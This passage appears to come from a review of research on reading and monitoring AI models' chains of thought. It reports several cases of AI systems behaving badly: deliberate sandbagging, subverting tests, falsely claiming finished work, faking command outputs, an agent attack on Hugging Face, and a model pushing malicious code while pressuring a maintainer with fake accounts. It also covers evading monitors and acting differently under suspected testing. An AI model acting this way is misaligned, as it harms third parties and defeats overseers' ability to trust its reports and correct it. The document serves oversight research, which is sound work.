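If readers struggle with raw chains, developers could train models to write clearer ones. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) examined whether this might make models less accurate. The researchers fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models to answer questions about which events in a passage happened at the same time. The training examples paired correct answers with one of four kinds of text: R1's raw chains, summaries of those chains, explanations that another model wrote afterwards, or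 correct reasoning that a program had assembled from the relevant facts. Training on R1's chains gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, and training on the program's reasoning gave lower accuracy than training on the summaries or explanations.

People preferred the texts in nearly the opposite order. The researchers showed each kind to a separate group of 25 participants, who rated five examples on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants rated their ability to follow each step without confusion at 3.46 for R1's chains, 4.54 for the summaries and 4.84 for the program's reasoning. They rated mental demand at 4.65 for R1's chains and 2.87 for the summaries.

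These ratings measure how clear a text felt, not how well readers understood the model's reasoning. Participants gave the program's reasoning 4.86 for helping them see why the model had reached its conclusion. But a program had assembled that text from the passage, so its tidy account made readers feel they understood a process it didn't describe.

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use chains only to improve performance and should write separate explanations for users. Their results support writing separate explanations for people who want an answer explained. They didn't test whether readers of any of the four texts could tell a right answer from a wrong one, so the results give no reason to withhold the chain from someone who is looking for errors.

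### More trust without better decisions

Text presented as a chatbot's thinking can raise trust in its advice even when the text plays no part in producing that advice. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people told a chatbot about a bad habit and a recent upsetting situation. For some of them, a "thinking" panel appeared for five seconds before the advice. It contained a sentence or two about the chatbot's aims, stressing either empathy or expert knowledge. Every group's advice came from the same prompt.

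The panel about expertise raised ratings of understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6 out of 100. The empathetic panel raised ratings of warmth from 4.0 to 4.7 out of 7. Neither significantly changed how competent the chatbot seemed or whether people wanted to use it again. One participant took the panel as confirmation that the chatbot had used reliable sources, although the researchers had only told the model to express reliance on expert knowledge. Others found the display fake or patronising.

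Higher trust may be harmless, or even useful, if the answers are good. Whether it improves decisions depends on which answers people start to accept. Suppose a tax adviser asks a model about 200 expenses, and it gets 100 right and 100 wrong. From the answers alone, the adviser accepts 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. That makes 120 good decisions, counting the 60 right answers accepted and the 60 wrong ones rejected. The adviser then sees the reasoning, which always reads plausibly, and accepts 20 more right answers and 20 more wrong ones. The adviser now accepts 140 answers instead of 100, but still makes 120 good decisions, by accepting 80 right answers and rejecting 40 wrong ones.

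If the model had been right 180 times out of 200, the same shift in acceptance rates would have raised the number of good decisions from 120 to 152. But a note telling the adviser to trust the model more could have produced the same gain. To find out whether the reasoning helps people judge answers, an experiment has to measure acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge whether R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough to read the reasoning but generally not enough to solve the problems. The study had five groups of 25 people. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

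| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Raw chain | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who saw the raw chain accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and practically the same share of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the paper uses to measure false trust, fell from 47.3% with no explanation to 41.9% with the chain. These figures don't fit the paper's conclusion that chains make people accept more answers whether or not they are right. The one-sided argument comes closer to the tax adviser's case, since it raised acceptance of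 both right and wrong answers.

Acceptance of wrong answers fell noticeably only when readers saw the arguments for and against. The drop was about seven points, which could easily be chance because each acceptance figure rests on roughly 100 judgments. The 15-point rise for the chain is less likely to be chance. Even so, readers of the chain accepted more than half of the wrong answers and judged only six in ten answers correctly overall.

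Prior knowledge seems to affect who benefits from reading the chain. Participants who said they couldn't solve a problem were right 58.9% of the time with the raw chain and 46.7% with the answer alone. Those who said they knew the answer immediately did best with no explanation, at 80.0%, and were right 63.6% of the time with the chain. These subgroups are small, but the pattern makes sense because people who can solve a problem can compare their own answer with the model's.

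Participants judged answers less accurately when they felt they had understood the reasoning. When they said the chain had helped them see how the model reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. A confusing chain may have made participants more cautious, an effect that a fluent summary could remove. But participants rated the chain after judging the answer, so some may have rated it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

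### Missing steps and confident wording

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested which faults people notice in a model's reasoning. They showed each of 800 online workers a picture, a short moral scenario, and a model's reasoning and verdict. For some workers, they had removed an important step from the reasoning, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail. Participants reported an error in 69% of the chains with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound chains. Missing steps were the most common fault the researchers found in unaltered chains from six models.

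Participants' odds of reporting an error were about 39% lower with confident phrases such as "without doubt" than with neutral wording. The confident phrases barely changed trust, so a survey of trust alone would have missed the effect.

Participants' trust in the system correlated strongly (0.82) with their agreement with its verdict. Park and colleagues infer that people trust a model whose conclusion they share, whatever its reasoning. But the reasoning had some effect, since average trust fell from 3.23 out of 7 for sound chains to 2.22 for those with an invented detail. Some of that fall may come from the order of the questions, because people who had just reported an error might lower their trust rating to be consistent. Participants also had little besides their own opinion to check the model's verdicts against, because moral questions have no answer key.

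The finding on missing steps matters most for the influences that researchers plant in hint tests, such as a professor's opinion. A chain of thought that omits the opinion contains no contradiction or invented fact for a reader to catch.

### Doctors and fact-checkers

Experts might make better use of an explanation because they can compare it with their own knowledge. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 20 cases with scans to each of 101 American radiologists. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that reasoning for the reader on request, so it was closer to an explanation in a final answer than to a raw chain of thought.

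Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the bare diagnosis. As with the exam problems, the reasoning mainly increased acceptance of correct advice. Radiologists who saw it followed GPT-4 at least 90% of the time when it was right, a little more often than the group with the bare diagnosis, and 30.4% of the time when it was wrong, about as often as that group. When the first choice on the list of five was wrong, radiologists who saw the list followed it between 63% and 80% of the time, much more often than either of the other groups followed a wrong diagnosis.

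It is less clear that reading the reasoning caused the gain. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave a short answer, so the radiologists who saw the reasoning also received slightly better advice. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant benefit from the reasoning on the cases where every format was equally right or equally wrong. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning contained a mistake, radiologists still followed the advice 94% of the time. They may have taken the text as a sign of care without checking its steps.

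References can have a similar effect. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which help from a model raised 46 physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When physicians judged that a cited source supported the model's advice, those who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they found no such support. But those who had been right resisted wrong advice 35% of the time when they found support, compared with 92% when they didn't. The physicians themselves decided what counted as support, so some may have judged a source favourably because they already found the advice convincing.

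Studies of the general public differ on whether explanations increase over-reliance, which means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies in an explanation reduced reliance on wrong ones. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren (2026) had non-experts judge claims with an AI system's help and gave them easy access to the underlying evidence. Explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation, according to the summary in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

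Access to evidence probably explains much of the difference. Warren's participants opened the evidence less often when they had a written explanation, but went back to it when the explanation seemed thin or flawed. Readers who have only the explanation can't do this. The physicians also had sources and still accepted wrong advice, so a citation doesn't protect readers who treat it as proof.

### Displays that readers can search and edit

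A better layout might make checking easier. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, compared plain text with three interactive displays of the same solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. The first showed one highlighted step at a time, the second turned the steps into simple code, and the third drew them as a graph. Each of the 125 students judged ten solutions. They were correct 73.5% of the time with plain text, 80.6% with highlighted steps, 82.5% with code and 85.6% with the graph.

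Nine of every ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who rejected all of them would have scored 90%, higher than any group did. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of whether the displays helped students accept sound reasoning. Zhou and colleagues also asked students to name the faulty step, and rejecting every solution would not help with that. The share who named it correctly rose from 66.1% with plain text to 85.2% with the graph, which is better evidence that the display helped. However, the solutions had only four to seven steps, far fewer than many raw chains of thought.

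In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 people GPT-5's solutions in six formats. Some solutions contained a planted error. Participants preferred solutions that began with a plan or split the problem into smaller ones, but they were better at finding and locating errors in ordinary step-by-step text. The formats they preferred also led them to report more errors in sound reasoning, and to trust solutions highly while being little inclined to check them.

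Zhou and colleagues left the reasoning unchanged and added colours, a summary of the problem and buttons for moving through the steps, so their result supports better tools for reading a given text. Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 write the solution in a different form each time, which could add sections for the reader to check. Their result is a warning against choosing a format because users say they like it.

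Some displays also let users change the reasoning. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) describes Hippo, which turns R1's chain into a tree of topics while the model writes it. Users can delete branches, add their own points or answer questions that the system marks for them. Sixteen people tried it on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take over an ailing parent's finances, and compared it with an editable plain-text chain. On a seven-point scale, they rated their sense of control 4.19 with the plain text and 5.75 with Hippo, their awareness of the model's assumptions 4.69 and 6.25, and their confidence in their decision 5.06 and 6.06. The dilemmas had no right answers, so the study could not test whether the higher confidence was justified. Seven participants said that Hippo made them more cautious about the final answer, and seven said it made them less cautious.

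Hippo helped mostly by prompting participants for information. One participant explained that a friend "tend[s] to gaslight a little", and the final answer included advice for that. Participants rarely edited the tree unless it contained a question for them, and one said they knew they could edit the plain text but didn't know where to start. Eleven of the 16 rarely or never read chains of thought in ordinary use, so few people may use a display that depends on them to look for problems unprompted.

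Editing the reasoning can improve the answer. In *Vis-CoT*, Pather and Krasniqi (2025) let users cut faulty branches from a graph of the reasoning and add their own premises. They report final answers up to 24 percentage points more accurate than without this interaction. This gain combines the model's work with the user's knowledge, and it doesn't measure how well the same user would judge an answer they couldn't correct.

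Agents are harder still to check, because a user may have to follow a long series of actions as well as the reasoning between them. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors and felt overwhelmed by long logs. Summaries shortened the logs but could hide mistakes. A new interface made users more confident, especially when they were wrong. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports a better result. Its 20 participants, who had experience of coding agents, understood logs and located errors more accurately and quickly with a visual display than with raw terminal text. Their experience and the steep learning curve of the first paper's interface may explain part of the difference. The coding study also used ten short excerpts from real sessions, each with a set question, which is easier than supervising an agent for hours. *Plans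 They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review.

### The dispute over "thinking"

Several participants in the chatbot study said the model was considering their situation during the pause before it gave advice. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) think the industry's vocabulary encourages this mistake. They would replace "reasoning traces" and "thinking traces" with "intermediate tokens", because the usual names imply that the text resembles the steps a person would take and lets the user see the model think. They call the metaphor dangerous because it confuses people about what these models are and how to use them, and leads to questionable research.

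Their main evidence is that a chain of thought can help a model even when it doesn't make sense. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports the experiments behind Kambhampati's remark that models can learn as well from false reasoning as from careful reasoning. If the text's usefulness in training doesn't depend on its meaning, its resemblance to human thought isn't evidence that the model works that way. The paper also advises against relying on these tokens for safety monitoring until better evidence links them to the model's internal computation.

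*State over Tokens* (2025) also argues that the text doesn't explain the model's process. It proposes that the tokens store the state of the work between runs of the model, much like the working memory that Korbak and colleagues describe. Tokens could do this even if their role differed from their English meaning, just as a knot in a handkerchief can remind the person who tied it to buy milk, although nobody else could read "milk" in it.

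Chains of thought are often readable. In Lanham and colleagues' television example, the model used the altered number as a reader would expect. The training experiments show that a model can learn from text whose meaning is wrong, but they don't show that every model ignores the meaning of what it writes. *Beyond Semantics* accepts that chains may be suited to the kind of causal analysis that Bogdan and colleagues carried out, but denies that an ordinary user can interpret them.

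The chain can also be useful to a reader without being a record of thought. Lim and colleagues set aside whether a text shows how the model reasoned and ask whether it helps people check the answer. A reader can test the text against something outside it. For example, a student can spot a wrong multiplication whatever produced it, and a developer can test a suspected misreading by correcting the prompt, as in the Georgia example.

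This reply doesn't justify quoting a chain of thought as proof of a motive, or taking "let me double-check" as proof that a check took place. Kambhampati and colleagues' warning applies to those uses even if the text is good enough for finding errors. We don't yet know whether a new name would make readers more careful. *Watching AI Think* compared different panels with no panel. A direct test would show people the same chain under the labels "thinking" and "intermediate tokens" and compare how many wrong answers they accept.

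## Audits, monitoring and incident investigations that used the chain

The people in these studies judged short pieces of reasoning one at a time. An auditor may have thousands of raw chains and a record of what the model did, and usually has a second model do most of the reading. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among what monitoring can detect. These can look alike when an auditor sees only the model's actions, but the auditor can sometimes tell from the chain which one occurred.

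### What an auditor can find in the chain

In one experiment, Guan and colleagues told a model that it would not be deployed if it turned out to have advanced knowledge of cybersecurity, then gave it a multiple-choice question on the subject. In one run, the model's chain included the words "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." A user who saw only the wrong answer would assume that the model didn't know the right one, but an auditor who searches the chain for such statements can find that the failure was deliberate. In another run, the model answered wrongly and its chain contained nothing suspicious, so the researchers couldn't tell whether it had failed on purpose.

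The chain can also help show whether a model took a shortcut deliberately or its code had a bug. Guan and colleagues set coding tasks that no program could complete without cheating, for example because the required running time was unachievable. If a program passes the tests anyway, the model must have subverted them. In one chain, the model considers interfering with the program's clock and calls this "arguably cheating", which rules out an accident. In another, the model doesn't mention a trick, and it tells the user in its answer that it has fixed the problem.

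Chains of thought sometimes include a suspicion that the task is a test, which the answer alone would rarely reveal. This matters because a model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested.

None of these statements is conclusive by itself. In the blackmail experiments, removing the model's remarks about its own survival barely changed its behavior, so an auditor has to check a stated intention against the model's actions.

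### Monitors with and without the chain

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, tested GPT-4o as a monitor for reward hacking by a stronger reasoning model on coding tasks. Monitoring could be far more effective when GPT-4o had access to the chain than when it had only actions and outputs. In December 2025, Guan and colleagues extended the comparison beyond reward hacking to a suite of 13 evaluations, built around three types of test.

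Intervention tests change one thing in the prompt and check whether a monitor can tell that the change influenced the model. They work like the hint tests, but some are closer to ordinary use. In one, the model diagnoses a patient from case notes that sometimes include the patient's own guess at the diagnosis.

Process tests use problems with only a few known ways to solve them. One problem is to calculate the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, from its average lifetime and the distance it travelled. Experts listed three valid solutions, each using particular results from relativity. A model that gets the right answer almost certainly used one of these solutions, so a monitor should be able to find that solution in the chain.

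Outcome-property tests cover behaviour that researchers can establish without reading the chain, as with the impossible coding tasks. In another example, a model is instructed to sabotage a copy of OpenAI's codebase while working on it. The monitor doesn't see the instruction and has to look for signs of sabotage.

All three use the score described earlier, which multiplies the share of real cases caught by the share of innocent cases cleared. Process tests count only the first share, because a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model took a wrong route. Intervention tests need another adjustment, since the model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must then be responsible for at least this share of the hinted answers:

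(85 − 25) ÷ 85 ≈ 71%

A monitor gets full marks for detection if it flags at least 71% of the hinted answers. If it flags 50%, it scores 50 ÷ 71, or about 0.7. This standard is lenient because, if the model followed the hint in 80% of runs and guessed in the rest, the hint was responsible for about 94% of the hinted answers.

GPT-5 Thinking, used as the monitor, got middling scores when it saw only the model's actions and answers. It did significantly better when it saw only the chain, and generally best when it saw everything. Longer chains were generally easier to monitor. A company can therefore sometimes replace a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, and get similar ability and better monitoring, though this takes more computation. Monitors also did better when the researchers asked the model follow-up questions and let the monitor read the new chain.

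In the tests of sabotage and impossible coding tasks, the only misses Guan and colleagues found seemed to come from wrong labels. They found real misses when a model lacked a tool or information it needed and claimed to have done the task anyway. As with the easy clues in METR's experiment, a lie like that takes no planning, so the model has little reason to write about it.

Extra text can also mislead a monitor. In a few cases during OpenAI's training runs, the researchers found that the final answer had fooled the monitor, apparently because the model had written it to get a high score from the system that assigned its rewards.

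The comparison between companies is less reliable. Relative to the length of their chains, o3-mini and GPT-5 scored highest and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowest, but every monitor was an OpenAI model and may have been better at interpreting chains from its own family. OpenAI also couldn't get the raw chains of the Claude 4 models or Gemini 2.5 and 3, so Guan and colleagues had to leave those models out.

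### How rare misbehaviour produces false alarms

Many of these tests include a large share of bad runs, but misbehaviour may be very rare in normal use. Suppose a company runs an agent a million times and 1 run in 10,000 is bad, so there are 100 bad runs. Its monitor catches 95% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones:

bad runs flagged = 95% of 100 = 95

good runs flagged = 1% of 999,900 = 9,999

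share of alarms that are right = 95 ÷ 10,094 ≈ 0.9%

About 99 in every 100 alarms are false, although the monitor would score 0.94 (0.95 × 0.99) on Guan and colleagues' measure. They chose a measure that doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is so that they could compare models that misbehave at different rates. But this also means a company can't tell from a high score how many false alarms its staff will have to investigate.

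If a second monitor with the same error rates checked the flagged runs and made its mistakes independently, it would again flag about 90 of the bad runs and 100 of the good ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be right. Two language models may well make the same mistakes, which would reduce the gain. Guan and colleagues say that false alarms have not been a major obstacle in their search for deception by OpenAI's internal coding agents, though they give no figures.

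After Anthropic identified four incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, it searched transcripts in two stages. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious. Finding the known incidents again is a useful check on the search, but it can't show how many incidents of an unfamiliar kind the search missed.

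### What outside auditors were allowed to read

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports less favourable results for the chain than OpenAI's tests. AISI asked models to find a hidden string in a simulated computer system while following stated rules. A monitor checked both their reasoning and their actions for attempts to cheat, such as searching the internet for a solution or attacking a system outside the task. Every model tried to cheat in some runs, often without mentioning it in its chain. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides for itself when to reason, rarely wrote a chain for these actions. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

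The two results differ partly because the tasks required different amounts of planning. Looking up a published solution takes no more planning than a permitted search, whereas a model must work out how to defeat an impossible test. When AISI asked the models afterwards about their conduct, they called the cheating wrong less than half the time. An auditor who relied on chains and confessions would therefore have missed many attempts that were visible in the models' actions.

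AISI could not include GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in its analysis of chains because it lacked full access to their reasoning. In a later investigation, it had full chains from all eight models it studied, including GPT-5.5. Access has also varied at Anthropic. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the company said in 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development. In 2026, it launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI the model first. Auditors can still find problems after a release, but too late for them to be fixed beforehand.

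The Decoder reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some in which they invented results or tried to hide what they had done.

Developers also test their own monitors. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade its chain monitors when testers tell them to, though perhaps only on tasks that need less reasoning. Such tests measure whether a model can evade the monitors, not how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI had seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and found it less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

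### What the chains added after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were working on ExploitGym tasks, in which an agent must use one specified weakness to break into a program and retrieve a flag. Some of these tasks were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to find out what had happened.

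The researchers worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI supplied a much larger one, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains. The researchers also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

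The agents' chains and messages suggested that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, although an attack on a site that hosts datasets could easily look like an attempt to steal the answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so investigators could not have explained the attack from the actual scoring system and needed evidence of what the agents believed.

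The chains also showed that the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

In some transcripts, the chain helped check the rest of the record. The agents had found a way to falsify the recorded results of their commands, and METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have returned "SPOOFTEST". According to METR's paraphrase, the agent then noted in its chain that the spoof did not return the actual output. All the falsifications METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

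The agents showed little interest in altering their chains, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read them. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR isn't sure why they ignored this risk, but suggests they may have learned to disregard it because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains. If so, this is the benefit Korbak and colleagues expect from leaving the chain unrewarded, although one incident can't establish the cause.

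Even with access to the chains, the investigators had a great deal to interpret. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the text. Its analysis often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. For example, when one agent used stolen credentials to propose malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description, the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had also made up about 5% of the attackers, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

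METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the chains, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property. METR therefore paraphrased others and marked the parts whose meaning it was unsure of. It states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. Readers can't check this or compare the paraphrases with the originals, so they have to rely on METR.

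### The attack by Claude Mythos 5

AISI had an incident in its own testing the same month. It had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a flag from a simulated network, with internet access enabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

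Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated characters. If it had good reason to believe this, the attack would have resulted from a factual mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, using the full chains and a series of experiments.

When a long task fills a model's context, the model writes a summary of its work and continues from that summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model resume the task while a simulator supplied the results of its commands, so nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, they asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

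After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people, so an auditor who had only questioned these models would have got a reassuring answer.

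The chains showed how the model dealt with evidence that its targets were real. In one excerpt from the follow-up runs, Mythos 5 considered posting in a public discussion, noted that a real user was active there, and then wrote that "this is presumably staged". It also often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. A human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file, so its presence was not evidence either way.

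Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 types of clearly invalid argument for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than the other models compared. The researchers call this motivated reasoning because the errors consistently favoured continuing the task. They counted the arguments in the model's answers to direct questions, but found similar ones in a preliminary look at its chains.

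The investigators write that analysing the chains was crucial to understanding the incident, but that they had no clear way to verify what the model wrote about itself. Chains from the attacking runs also often did not address the main question. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of these runs included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

A bad excuse in the chain can also mislead a monitor. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a separate incident, because the model's invalid reasoning would have seemed to justify its actions. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research that also found monitoring could fail when the reasoning is the main clue. To avoid this error, a monitor has to check the chain against other information.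 In AISI's case, the useful check would have been whether the maintainer's project was on the list of permitted targets.

### Good behaviour and suspicion of a test

To measure how common such attacks were, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task and, when it did not, the main reason stated in its chain of thought.

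| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
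| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 look equally safe if an auditor counts only deliveries, but the chains suggest that GPT-5.5 stopped mostly because the attack was too difficult. It might therefore go further if an attack were easier. The researchers treat the reasons for stopping as indicative, since a chain often contained several and some were hard to classify.

Opus 5.5's result has a different weakness. Anthropic's newer models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to write that they might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models had better values or were better at recognising tests.

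The problem is more acute with Claude Mythos 5.2. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests of a pre-release version, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), AISI also found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

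Suppose an auditor runs 100 tests, the model behaves well in all of them, and 96 of the chains mention a suspicion that it is being tested. If the suspicion made no difference, the 100 clean runs would imply, with 95% confidence, that the model misbehaves in at most about 3% of such situations. If the suspicion improved its behaviour, only the other four runs would be evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the task is real. Four clean runs are compatible, at the same confidence level, with a misbehaviour rate as high as 53%.

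AISI's figure means that good behaviour in the audit is weak evidence about what Mythos 5.2 will do elsewhere. It doesn't show that the model was pretending, because a model can consider that a task might be a test without believing it, and a well-behaved model might act the same whether or not it believed it. The remaining 4% of cases aren't fully reliable either, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down. When researchers asked Mythos 5 an open question about the purpose of the simulated challenges, it identified them as at least partly an alignment test 45% of the time, but it had raised the idea in its chain in only 2% of runs. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers.

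Suspicion can also distort an audit in the opposite direction, because a model that thinks nothing around it is real may do things it would avoid in normal use. In the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the rules of the task, but it is harder to predict from them how the model would act in normal use.

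Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 had said this about real people, so a model that believes it is in a simulation may also behave badly outside one. Auditors can at least see from the raw chain how often they face this problem. Someone with only the final answers from the Mythos 5.2 tests would not know that the model had considered in nearly every case that it might be in a test.

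Some audits directly study how well models can tell a test from real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated AI company as research assistants to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and separately examined this ability. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* covers the work on three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5.

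### Experts' expectations in *Loss of Oversight*

Before these incidents, AISI had warned that auditors might lose some of this evidence. For *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profit organisations and universities, and reviewed the research literature. They considered auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating after something goes wrong. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers act to preserve them.

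UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report, says that existing methods largely work well on today's systems but depend on properties that may not last, such as reasoning in text and a limited ability to game tests. The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. One is a change to designs that let a model reason entirely in its internal state, which would leave no chain to use as evidence. The experts disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant.

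They also disagreed about whether monitoring a model's actions and blocking or reversing suspicious ones would be enough to prevent harm. The Hugging Face attack gives each side some support. An attack on another company's servers is unacceptable whatever the agent's reasons, so a monitor of actions alone could in principle have stopped it. But the agents had also learned to falsify some records of their actions, and with only those records, investigators would have learned much less about why hundreds of agents joined in.

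Another dispute was over whether honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, give meaningful evidence about a model before release. The figure for Mythos 5.2 strengthens the doubters' case, at least for tests in which the model behaves well. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. They recommend that developers track and report changes in these properties, and invest in other methods as a fallback. AISI has since tracked these properties in its own tests before release.

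## Training experiments and accidents that changed the chain

A developer can also accidentally damage this evidence by letting what a model writes in its chain affect its reward. Training can then change the chain's wording as well as the model's behaviour, and the wording may be easier to change. OpenAI produced this effect deliberately in 2025. In 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed training in which a grader had read the chains by mistake.

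### How a penalty can teach silence

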